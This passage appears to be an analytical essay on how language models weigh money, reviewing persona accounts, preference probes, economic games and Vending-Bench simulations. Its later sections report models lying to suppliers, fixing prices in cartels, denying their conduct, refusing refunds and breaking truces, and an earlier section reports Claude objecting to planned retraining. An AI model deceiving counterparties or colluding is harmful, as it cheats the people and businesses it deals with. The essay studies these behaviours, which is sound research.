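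In the strictest version of the idea, which Marks and colleagues consider somewhat too strong, a model's answer is an average over the characters who might be speaking:

P(refuse) = Σ P(character | prompt) × P(refuse | character).

Suppose a base model reads an offer of the $15-or-$10 toss. It gives a 60% chance that the speaker is an office worker, who refuses 80% of the time, and a 40% chance that the speaker is a poker player, who refuses 20% of the time. The model then refuses 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the time. If post-training raises the office worker's probability to 95%, the refusal rate rises to 77%, although each character still refuses as often as before. A prompt that mentions a casino could lower the rate again by making the poker player more likely.

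Training that has nothing to do with money can also change these probabilities. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the answer that training rewards. If a careful character would refuse 90% of requests for bomb-making instructions, and a reckless one 60%, each training example with a refusal multiplies the odds of the careful character over the reckless one by 1.5, and ten independent examples multiply them by about 58. A careful character is also more likely to turn down bets, which may be why Ouyang and colleagues' Mistral copies staked less after training on examples of good conduct.

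### Is a reliable default enough?

Even if all this is true, it may make little practical difference. People behave differently as parents, negotiators and poker players, but it still makes sense to talk about a person's attitude to money. If the Assistant handles nearly every request and always weighs money in the same way, its λ is the one a customer or a bank needs to know, and it matters little that the same model could also play a miser.

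This argument is good as long as the model is playing its default character. But businesses write their own prompts, like the one that casts the vending agent as Charles Paxton, and such a prompt could create a character who doesn't mind paying a fine. The accountant still has his own job to lose after the play, but it is unclear whether anything in a model still gives money the same weight once its role has changed.

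Marks and colleagues report some evidence that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's voice. They wrote a user message in which the user tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to assign, and stopped just before the result. In one version, heads meant a probability question about dice, and tails meant a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it generally favoured the result that led to the task the Assistant prefers, while its base model usually gave both results about the same probability.

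The model was writing the user's words here, so a preference that existed only in the Assistant's replies should not have affected them. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations. The model itself may have acquired the preferences, it may expect stories to turn out as the Assistant would prefer, or the Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters. In the poisoning example, the model may also have been avoiding harmful text. A version in which the Assistant gains $15 on heads and loses $10 on tails would test whether a preference about money carries over in the same way.

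A model might also pursue a goal by choosing between characters. Marks and colleagues describe a model trained to keep users engaged. It might learn to switch to whichever character a user finds most engaging, even if none of the characters has the goal of keeping users engaged. Similarly, a model trained to make profits could play a charming shopkeeper with customers and a hard bargainer with suppliers. Asking either character about money would not reveal the model's drive for profit.

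### A probe for what each character prefers

Gilg and colleagues looked inside two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, to see whether different characters share a mechanism for preferring things. They studied choices between tasks, such as solving a maths problem or writing a story, not between sums of money.

They collected 6,000 tasks, including ordinary requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. The model saw two tasks at a time and chose which to complete, and the researchers used these choices to calculate a utility for each task. They then recorded the model's internal activity at the end of each task's prompt and fitted a linear probe, a formula that predicts the utility from that activity:

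predicted utility = w · x + b.

Here x is the list of numbers that describes the activity, w gives each number a weight, and b is a constant. The researchers fitted the probe on 4,000 tasks, used 1,000 to adjust it and tested it on the last 1,000. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.87 with the measured utilities for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. The predictions were nearly as good on topics left out of the fitting. A similar probe that used a separate model's representation of the text did worse, so the original probe seems to detect more than what a task is about.

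The probe's scores also changed with the character the model played. On Gemma, carrying out a harmful task normally scored 4.5 points lower than carrying out a matching harmless one. When the prompt cast the model as Damien Kross, a man who enjoys cruelty, the harmful task scored 1.2 points higher than the harmless one. On Qwen, the gap shrank but didn't reverse. Smaller changes to the prompt also shifted the scores in both models. For example, adding "you adore cheese" raised the scores of tasks about cheese. These shifts closely matched the changes in the models' choices.

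Gilg and colleagues tested how much the characters share by taking a probe trained on Gemma's Assistant and applying it to six other characters, including a slacker, a mathematician and a power-hungry strategist. The probe predicted every character's preferences better than the Assistant's own preferences did. For one character, Kross, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the character's preferences, compared with −0.15 for the Assistant's preferences.

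A correlation of 0.24 is still weak, and each probe's predictions were biased towards the character it was trained on. The researchers found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying all the characters. This is some evidence that the model itself has no stable valuation, at least of tasks.

They also tested whether the direction w affects choices. In Gemma, they added it to the activity on one task's words and subtracted it from the activity on the other's. The model then chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the strength and sign of the change. The same direction worked on the other six characters, with an average range of about 5% to 95%, while a random direction had no effect. Using w could even make Kross choose a harmless task, so the direction does more than make the model follow its persona prompt.

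None of the steering methods they tried had a comparable effect on Qwen. The probe also failed to carry over when they trained Qwen to be a sadist instead of describing one in the prompt. The Assistant's probe had a correlation of −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe had one of 0.05 with the Assistant's. In the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, however, the Assistant's probe did carry over to characters that other researchers had trained into the model. Characters may therefore share less in larger models, or after some kinds of training.

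### Telling a model to be cautious or bold

Experiments on money have mostly changed the character through the prompt. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, gave ten models a standard set of ten choices. In question i, option A pays $2.00 with a probability of i/10 and $1.60 otherwise, while option B pays $3.85 or $0.10 with the same probabilities. Their average payoffs are

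A: 1.60 + 0.04i

B: 0.10 + 0.375i.

B is better on average from the fifth question on, so a risk-neutral player chooses A four times and then switches. Choosing A more often is a sign of risk aversion. Nobody can lose money in this task, so it doesn't measure λ.

Across 35 runs of each prompt, most models made considerably different choices when told to be "highly cautious and risk-avoiding" than when told to be an adventurer who loves risk. The two exceptions were DeepSeek-chat, which took more risks when told to be cautious, and Llama 3.1 8B, which hardly changed.

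Neither exception is good evidence of a stable valuation. DeepSeek-chat responded to the role, but in the wrong direction. Llama gave 138 unwanted answers over 450 requests, so it may have had difficulty with the task. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, prompts for boldness and caution greatly changed the same Llama model's score on an investor questionnaire. A role may change a model's answers about risk more easily than its choice of lottery.

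The other models' responses are also weak evidence on this question, because a prompt to avoid risk already specifies the behaviour. A model with a stable valuation could follow the prompt, just as a stockbroker who likes risk can invest cautiously for a client.

A role that doesn't mention risk is a better test. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek's reasoning model were more cautious when told they were a woman than when told they were a man. Many studies find the same difference between women and men. Changing the character's sex doesn't change the payoffs or give the model a new goal, so the persona account is the only one of the three that predicts this result. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did not respond to the character's sex, and Mazyaki and colleagues describe them as mostly risk-neutral. The two models' explanations referred to expected value, which fits calculation better than imitation.

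Prompts can describe greed as well as caution. In Zhang and colleagues' dictator game, Llama gave away 22.1% of the money when playing a "selfish decision maker", although a completely selfish player would give nothing. It may have been imitating selfish people as writers usually portray them, who still give a little, or it may have kept some of the Assistant's generosity in the role. Both explanations fit the persona account, which makes that account hard to test. A fairer test would have people predict what a described miser would do before the model plays him.

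Wealth is harder to vary without changing the task. Reusens and colleagues' travel assistants spent freely for a guest whose company paid, and very little for a student on a tight budget. But the assistants were serving these guests, not playing them, so the results don't show how a model would spend money as a rich or poor character.

### Gambling on someone else's behalf

*Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the winnings would go to the model itself, a human or another AI. Nine models chose between a sure number of game tokens and a fifty-fifty gamble worth ten tokens on average. The table shows the sure amount that each model valued as highly as the gamble, so a lower number means more caution. A risk-neutral model scores about 9.5, because the sure amounts were whole numbers and it switches from the gamble to the sure amount between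 9 and 10.

| Model | For itself | For a human | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

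The first five models in the table were clearly more cautious when playing for a human than for themselves. This could happen without a change of character, because the prompt asked the models to estimate what the human would want. People tend to dislike risk, so a model could follow the human's preferences while its own stayed the same. The layout of the test also affected Opus 5. In a separate experiment, the sure amount it valued as highly as the gamble changed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether it saw the options together or one at a time, which is more than the 1.12-token difference between playing for itself and for a human.

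GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer for everyone, which could reflect either a stable valuation or a calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are consistent because they calculate expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. A model that maximises whatever number the prompt contains would treat tokens and dollars alike, so its consistency would not show that it values money in particular.

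But GPT-5.6 Sol didn't follow this rule everywhere. When the gambles were in dollars, it was risk-neutral at an average payoff of $10, but at $10 million it would accept a sure amount about 8% below the average. For Opus 5, the discount grew from about 5% to 15%. One fixed valuation could produce this pattern if each extra dollar counted for less as sums grew. The model could also produce it by playing a character who is careful with $10 million because most people would be.

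### Does an offer of payment change anything?

Mikaelson and colleagues then told the models what the tokens were worth. When the model played for itself or another AI, more tokens meant extra GPU cores (computing power for future tasks) or stronger steering towards helpful behaviour. When it played for a human, each token was worth $10. All nine models except GPT-5.6 Sol responded to at least one of these consequences, usually by becoming more cautious. Gemini 3.8 Flash became more cautious when a human's money was at stake but did not respond to the GPU cores or the steering. Opus 5 responded to both, but the human's money made no clear difference to its choices.

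These results suggest that what counts as a reward depends on the model. In another scenario, an AI system could either make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review or take a gamble that would allow it 80 or 10, with an average of 45. In a sample answer, Opus 5 chose the 14 and wrote that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated the average and chose the gamble over a guaranteed 34. An offer of more autonomy might therefore attract one model but have no effect on another, or put it off. None of these experiments offered dollars to the model itself.

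In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding three numbers or counting the zeros in a grid. Every model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts. Average accuracy was 68.5% with a neutral prompt, 68.1% when the prompt said there was no pay and 68.6% when it promised $0.50 per correct answer. When the prompt also told the model that it was a human participant, accuracy was 68.6% with or without the promise of pay.

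Belotti and colleagues conclude that language models have no effort to adjust, because each answer comes from a fixed computation. This conclusion is too strong for reasoning models, which can write more or fewer steps before answering. These models had little opportunity to do so in the experiment, because the researchers set adjustable reasoning to "high" and capped each response at 2,048 tokens. Accuracy on four of the tasks was already at least 90%, and counting zeros may have been too hard for most of the models. A test in which the model decides how long to work would be more informative.

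A person who earns nothing for adding numbers may get careless, so a model faithfully playing an unpaid human participant should make more mistakes than one playing a paid participant. The models scored the same in both cases, so a role that can change which lottery a model picks doesn't necessarily change how well it does a task.

Nobody paid the models in that experiment, but Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made Claude 3 Opus an offer and kept it. His prompts described fictional plans to train the model in ways it tends to oppose, such as teaching it to dismiss animal welfare, and gave it a way to object. In two scenarios, it objected 85% and 75% of the time. When the prompt promised to send objections to Anthropic's model welfare lead, the rates rose to 94% and 92%. Adding a promise to spend at least $2,000 on the model's interests made little difference.

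Greenblatt suggests that the sum may have been too small, or that Claude may not care much about resources. But objections were already so common that even an attractive offer could hardly have made them more common. Offering the money without the welfare lead's attention would have been a better test.

The welfare lead discussed the money with Claude in follow-up conversations and donated $4,000 to charities. Half went to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Claude had proposed, and most of the rest went to animal charities. Most of Claude's requests were for work on good values in AI or for causes that the fictional training had threatened. Money was only a means to an end in these requests, and one would expect a helpful, ethical Assistant to support the same causes. In one conversation, though, Claude said it had no interests or needs that required a budget.

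## When the other side can respond

In the ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, the second player (the responder) can refuse an offer and leave both players with nothing. Human proposers offer about 40% of the money on average, and responders often reject offers below 20%. A responder who cared only about money would accept one cent rather than get nothing, and a proposer who knew this would offer one cent.

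An offer of 40% can be selfish. Suppose responders always accept $50 out of $100, accept $40 in 95% of cases and accept $20 in half. Offering $50 then earns the proposer $50, offering $40 earns an average of 0.95 × $60 = $57, and offering $20 earns an average of 0.5 × $80 = $40. Of these three offers, a greedy proposer would choose $40, which an observer could mistake for kindness. In the dictator game, the same proposer would offer nothing, while a player who dislikes unequal shares would offer about as much as before.

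### Ten models with and without a veto

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) made this comparison with ten models. They took most of their wording from a 2011 experiment in which villagers in Northeast India divided sums of 20 to 20,000 rupees. The largest sum was worth about 1,600 hours of local wages, and they added a stake of 200,000 rupees for the models. Each model played each game 150 times at every stake with no savings, and 150 times with savings of 493 rupees.

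The instructions encourage low offers by telling the proposer that a responder who wants money should accept anything, so the smallest offer leaves the proposer with the most. The villagers offered 19% on average, which is a better benchmark here than the usual 40%.

The table averages each model's results over the five stakes. The paper calls two of the models GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1, but its list of technical names shows that they were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

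| Model | Gave as dictator | Offered when the other side could refuse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% | 19% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |

The first five models offered more when the other side could refuse, although GPT-3.5 did the reverse when dividing 200,000 rupees. The other five mostly offered less. The oddest case was Kimi K1.5, which had 200 rupees to divide and offered about one rupee to a player who could refuse, but gave 94 to one who couldn't.

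Polachek and colleagues conclude that half the models don't understand the strategic side of the game. That may be too harsh, because the two prompts differ in more than the veto. The ultimatum prompt includes a whole paragraph of advice that a sensible responder accepts anything and the proposer should therefore offer the minimum, while the dictator prompt has only two sentences of such advice. A model that follows the advice would offer less in the ultimatum game, as Kimi did. Removing the advice from both prompts would show how many of the five still offer less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game.

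In one run with 20 rupees, DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included the findings that proposers in experiments tend to offer 30–40% and that people often reject less than 20%. The reasoning compared these findings with the advice to offer the minimum, and R1 settled on 5 rupees. Such findings are relevant here because a proposer needs to estimate what the other side will accept, whereas Phi 4 had misapplied them to the dictator game. In most runs, though, the advice must have had more influence on R1, since its most common offer was a single rupee.

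### Bigger pots, savings and a repeated sentence

The villagers offered 24% of 20 rupees but 12% of 20,000 rupees, although only 24 proposers played for the largest sum. This is plausibly because rejecting even a small share of a large sum costs the responder a lot of money, so proposers can risk a lower offer. In the researchers' regression, offers fall by about 4.6 percentage points when the pot is ten times larger.

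Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a smaller share of the pot each time the stakes rose. Polachek and colleagues take this as a sign that the model may consider the value of the stakes. But a model that always offered the smallest coin would show the same steady decline, since one rupee is 5% of 20 and 0.5% of 200. As the pot grew a thousandfold, Gemini's average offer did rise from about 1 rupee to roughly 20, but that was still close to offering nothing.

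In the dictator game, GPT-5 gave away 46% of 20 rupees, 13% of 2,000 and 47% of 200,000. This pattern is hard to explain with any fixed weight on money.

Savings made no significant difference to the villagers' offers. Nine of the ten models offered less when the prompt gave them 493 rupees of their own, and for GPT-4 and Kimi the drop was about 15 points. A player with savings can better afford a refusal, which might justify a slightly lower offer. But 493 rupees is a lot compared with a stake of 20 rupees and almost nothing compared with 200,000, so a calculating player would have little reason to change its offer at the largest stake. The regression gives only one average effect for all the stakes, so it can't show whether savings mattered less to the models at larger stakes.

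An even smaller change to the prompt had a larger effect. The ultimatum game prompt already began by asking the model to respond as if it were human, and a second version repeated that request near the end. Offers rose by about 30 points for Kimi, 21 for Opus 4.5 and 15 for GPT-4, while Sonnet 4.5's fell by 7, to exactly 30% in all 1,500 runs.

The repeated sentence changes neither the payoffs nor the responder, so a stable valuation can't explain these jumps. The persona account fits them better, though the imitation isn't very accurate. As the pot grew, Opus 4.5's offers under the original prompt fell almost as steeply as the villagers' did. After the second reminder to be human, they hardly fell at all.

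### Offers to people and offers to machines

Araujo and Uhlig gave six models a plainer version of the game, without advice on how to play and with pots from $10 to $10,000. They varied whether the model played for itself or advised a person, and whether the other side was a person or another AI. They also asked each model for the lowest share it would accept or advise a person to accept.

| Model | Average offer | Lowest acceptable share |
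|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 8% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled into a 32B model | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Araujo and Uhlig sort the answers into three patterns. In "Spock mode" a model keeps nearly everything, in "human mode" it offers about half, and in "altruistic mode" it gives away well over half. The same model can show all three. Llama 3.3 gave away about 92% of a $10 pot when it played for itself against another AI, but recommended offering about 20% when a person asked for advice.

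When the distilled DeepSeek model played for itself, it offered a person about half at every stake, but its offer to another AI fell from about 54% of $10 to about 6% of $10,000. Nothing in the prompt gave the other AI a different goal or told it to accept less, so the difference must have come from the model, perhaps from an expectation that machines accept any offer above zero, as textbook game theory predicts.

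The generous offers should be interpreted with caution. The question describes the whole pot as money "to distribute", and the answer form has two boxes, "keep" and "distribute", so a model that meant to share the pot fairly could have put all of it under "distribute". This can't account for every case. In one answer, Mistral explained that it would keep $1 and give the other side $9 because a larger offer is more likely to succeed. Many explanations treat refusal as the main danger and generosity as a way to avoid it, so some apparent altruism may be bad bargaining. Other explanations use game theory loosely or wrongly, for example by recommending tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated play, in a game with one round.

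The minimum shares also provide a check on the inequity-aversion estimates from the dictator game. In the Fehr–Schmidt formula, α measures how much a player minds having less. With the pot set to 1, accepting a share s below one half is worth s − α(1 − 2s), and refusing is worth 0. A responder should therefore accept only if

s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The human α of 0.49 predicts a minimum of about 25%, which is close to what people do. Cook and colleagues' estimates, from 1.10 to 3.30, predict minimums of 34% to 43%. Four of the six models here would accept far less than that, and less than the human figure too. This adds to the doubt about the size of those estimates, because a player's dislike of having less shows up much more clearly when it can reject a bad offer than when it divides the money. It doesn't directly contradict them, since the two studies tested different models. Mistral's minimum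 of 47% does fit a strong dislike of having less, but it also fits a habit of answering 0.5 when asked for a number between 0 and 1.

### Money left on the table

Araujo and Uhlig then calculated how much of the best possible payoff each proposer gave up. They assumed that a human responder would accept 25% or more, and for an AI responder they used the average minimum offer that the model itself would accept. If the responder's minimum is 25%, for example, the proposer could keep 75%. A proposer who offers half gives up a third of that, and one who offers 20% loses all of it because the responder rejects the offer.

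By this measure, every model gave up a substantial part of the money in at least some set-ups. Llama 3.3 lost 96% when it played for itself, because it gave nearly everything away. The researchers suggest that training for helpfulness and politeness may have made the models bad at earning money.

Some of the losses came from offers that were too low, which excess politeness can't explain. When Gemma 3 advised a person who faced another person, it lost 100% of the possible payoff because it recommended offers far below 25%. GPT-5 mini lost about 92% in the same situation, also mainly because it recommended offers that the calculation counts as refused. Both models seem to have followed the textbook solution without accounting for people's tendency to turn down insulting offers.

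The cut-off also exaggerates some losses. When GPT-5 mini played an AI facing a person, the minimum offer it would accept averaged around 1%. An offer of one cent out of $10 falls below that, so the calculation treats it as a certain refusal and a total loss, although many runs might have accepted it. A better estimate would compare each offer with the whole range of minimums instead of the average.

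### Do reasoning models share less?

Two papers from 2025, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* and *Corrupted by Reasoning*, found that reasoning models tend to be less cooperative than ordinary ones. Both used public goods games. In a typical version, four players each have $10 and can put any of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Players get back only 50 cents for each dollar they contribute, so a selfish player contributes nothing. But if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with $20.

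The 2026 results partly agree. In the dictator game, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 all gave less than GPT-4, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5. But in the ultimatum game, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made the two highest average offers of the ten models. So reasoning may make a model's generosity depend more on whether giving earns it more, which it doesn't in a public goods game, rather than make the model less generous in general. R1's tiny ultimatum offers are an exception, though they make sense if R1 was acting on the claim in the prompt about what responders accept.

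The prompt can outweigh the effect of reasoning. GPT-5 offered 45% when told to answer like a human, while GPT-5 mini offered 8% without that instruction. They are different models, but both can reason, and the gap between their offers is about as large as the gap between R1's and GPT-5's.

### A year of selling drinks

These games end after one reply, but in Vending-Bench, suppliers and customers keep responding for a simulated year. Each agent starts with $500. Vending-Bench Arena adds rival agents at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another, but Andon Labs scores each on its own balance.

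Claude Opus 4.6 drew attention to the test in February 2026. Inc. reported that it finished with about $8,017 on average, compared with about $5,478 for Gemini 3 Pro. Some of its methods were dishonest. According to Claude World, it won a 40% discount by telling a supplier that it bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them, when it also bought elsewhere. It later listed refund avoidance among its successes. In the arena, it organised its three rivals into a price-fixing cartel. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* adds that it steered competitors towards expensive suppliers and denied having done so months later.

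Opus 4.8, released in May, behaved better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports none of the lies or attempts to control rivals seen in earlier models, and less price-fixing. But Opus 4.8 was also much worse at running the business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run it spent over $9,000 on a "membership". It also often left its vending machine mostly empty.

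Two weeks later, Claude Fable 5 showed much of the earlier conduct again. In the five arena runs covered by Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent around six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. Even after adjusting for the number of emails, its rate of emails about coordination was more than double Opus 4.8's.

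The table compares these models with later ones. The balances come from runs without rival agents, while the conduct comes from both versions of the test. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were not in the top ten on Andon Labs' leaderboard, where the tenth-best result was $7,343.

| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Fixed prices; lied to suppliers, rivals and customers |
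| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Deceptive and sought power over rivals |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted true prices to suppliers; refused to collude |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | below $7,343 | Sometimes fixed prices |
| Claude Fable 5 | below $7,343 | Proposed cartels; lied to a supplier |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined cartels in all six arena games |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers; kept goods it hadn't paid for |
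| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals; hid duplicate shipments |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers; refused refunds; didn't collude |

Small differences in balance mean little, because each average covers only five or six runs. The leaderboard gives Opus 5 a margin of about $2,100 either way, which is too wide to rank it confidently above Opus 4.7.

Dishonesty doesn't predict success very well. The most profitable model never lied, while Fable 5 schemed more than its rivals and still came last in the arena, behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. But an individual lie can get a model a better price. Opus 5.5 was buying sodas at $1.35 when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the supplier matched the invented price. This was a lie rather than a lapse of memory by Andon Labs' standard, which requires either that the true figure was in front of the model or that its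 reasoning shows it made the number up.

### When a truce pays

The broken truces are the closest thing in Vending-Bench to a refused offer, because each side can punish the other. A model that calculates how to reach the highest balance should keep an agreement only as long as doing so increases that balance.

Suppose two machines earn $30 a day each while both keep prices high. An agent that secretly undercuts the other earns $50 a day, and once the rival notices, a price war leaves each with $15. With T days left, keeping the truce is worth 30T. If the rival notices after one day, breaking it is worth

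50 + 15(T − 1),

which is more than 30T only in the last two days. If the rival takes a week to react, breaking the truce is worth

7 × 50 + 15(T − 7),

and this is the better choice for anyone with 7 to 16 days left. A slow or trusting rival therefore makes betrayal profitable much earlier.

TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that Opus 5 broke eleven truces, GPT-5.6 Sol two and Kimi K3 one. After abandoning its deal with Kimi K3, Opus 5 didn't mention the change for a week, during which both competitors undercut Kimi. That fits the calculation, but the number of broken truces isn't enough to distinguish calculation from habit. To tell them apart, one would need to know how many days remained each time, how quickly the rival reacted and whether the break raised Opus 5's earnings. An agent that broke truces at random, or too early to profit, wouldn't be a good maximiser.

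Opus 4.8 used the threat of a price war to hold a cartel together, warning a rival that such a war would ruin the rival first and asking it to return to the agreed prices. In one run, it considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, decided that the rules didn't forbid coordination, and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. In another, it declined to collude because collusion was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs contrasts this reasoning with that of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused to collude on grounds of integrity.

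A penalty might therefore work on Opus 4.8 even if it had no moral objection to price-fixing. But the evidence is the model's own account of its reasons, and nobody varied the size of a fine in these runs to see whether its conduct changed.

### Does the human-like character break down?

One possible interpretation is that models have a fair-minded, human-like manner that breaks down once profit is at stake. Their behavior in the vending machine task would then reflect their underlying disposition better than their behavior in the sharing games does.

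The obvious problem with this reading is that the Vending-Bench prompt includes an instruction that only the model's own winnings count, and most sharing games don't. Even in the dictator game, which has no rivals or year-long business, models gave much less when the prompt described a selfish decision maker or made them advisers to a player who wanted as many points as possible.

Price-fixing is also human behavior. Business people have long formed cartels, invented rival quotes and dodged refunds, and they have written about it. A model could have learned both the even split and the cartel from pretraining text, the first from passages about sharing and the second from passages about trade. The vending results count against the narrower idea that a model's default politeness will carry over to any job.

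The money is also simulated, and the models often recognize this. Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it in the same run. Elsewhere it reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers weren't real. Betraying friends in a board game doesn't make someone a bad person, and the same may be true of a model in a simulation. Petersson, of Andon Labs, replies in TechFeed's report that nobody has established whether models distinguish a benchmark from real business as reliably as people distinguish games from life.

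Fable 5 lied and colluded but refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to make it. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids what is easy to detect more than what is harmful. Alternatively, its training may have covered fraud more thoroughly than tacit agreements on soda prices.

Conduct also changed from one release to the next under much the same task. Among Claude models, Opus 4.7 lied and colluded, Opus 4.8 behaved more mildly, Fable 5 returned to lying and collusion, and Opus 5.5 lied but wouldn't join a cartel. One would expect less variation if a profit goal alone were enough to show that a model's good conduct was superficial. Developers rarely publish enough about their training to show which part of it caused the changes, and good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. TechFeed notes that, five days before Andon Labs published its arena results,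 Anthropic had reported a lower rate of deception for Opus 5 than for its other recent models.

A model whose character broke down over money would be fair in the dictator game and ruthless in the vending test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of the few models with some evidence from both. As a dictator it gave away 41% on average, despite the advice to give the minimum, and in the vending test it turned down collusion. Opus 4.5 gave away 3% and was among the rivals that joined Opus 4.6's cartel. These results suggest that models behave consistently across the two settings, but with only two models and a handful of runs, this could easily be chance.

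Results differ again in real markets with real people. In December 2025, Anthropic and *The Wall Street Journal* gave Claude agents $1,000 to run a vending kiosk in the newspaper's offices. Futurism reports that the business was ruined after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. An agent focused only on profit would be unlikely to buy these. In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents traded real goods on behalf of 69 people. A bad bargain left somebody worse off, but the bargaining shows how each agent pursued another person's interests. Neither case can be compared directly with the vending arena, because the goods, people and instructions all differ.

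### The run without a profit goal

The cleanest control would change only the instruction and keep the same suppliers, rivals and customers. None of the results above comes from such a run. The contrast between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 shows that the model matters, but not how much the goal matters.

It would be better to give some agents a different explicit goal, such as satisfying as many customers as possible, than to delete the sentence about the bank balance. Without that sentence, an agent that manages a vending machine will probably still assume that it should make money, just as a new employee would. A second change, removing the name Charles Paxton and leaving the model as its usual Assistant, would separate the effect of the character from that of the target.

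Such a test would need more runs than Andon Labs usually reports. An experimenter would need about 22 runs under each instruction to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in misconduct from 75% of runs to 33%, which is the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. A solo run costs about $476 in fees with Opus 5.5 and $104 with GPT-6 Sol, so comparing two instructions would cost about $21,000 with Opus 5.5 or $4,600 with GPT-6 Sol. Testing for cartels would cost more because they need several agents, but lies to suppliers and ignored refunds occur in solo runs.

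The choice of misconduct also matters, because an agent whose goal is to satisfy customers may still invent a rival supplier's quote to get cheaper stock and lower its prices. That goal gives it no such reason to ignore a complaint about a stale sandwich. If Opus 5.5 began paying refunds under the new goal, the instruction to maximise its balance would most likely have caused its earlier refusals.
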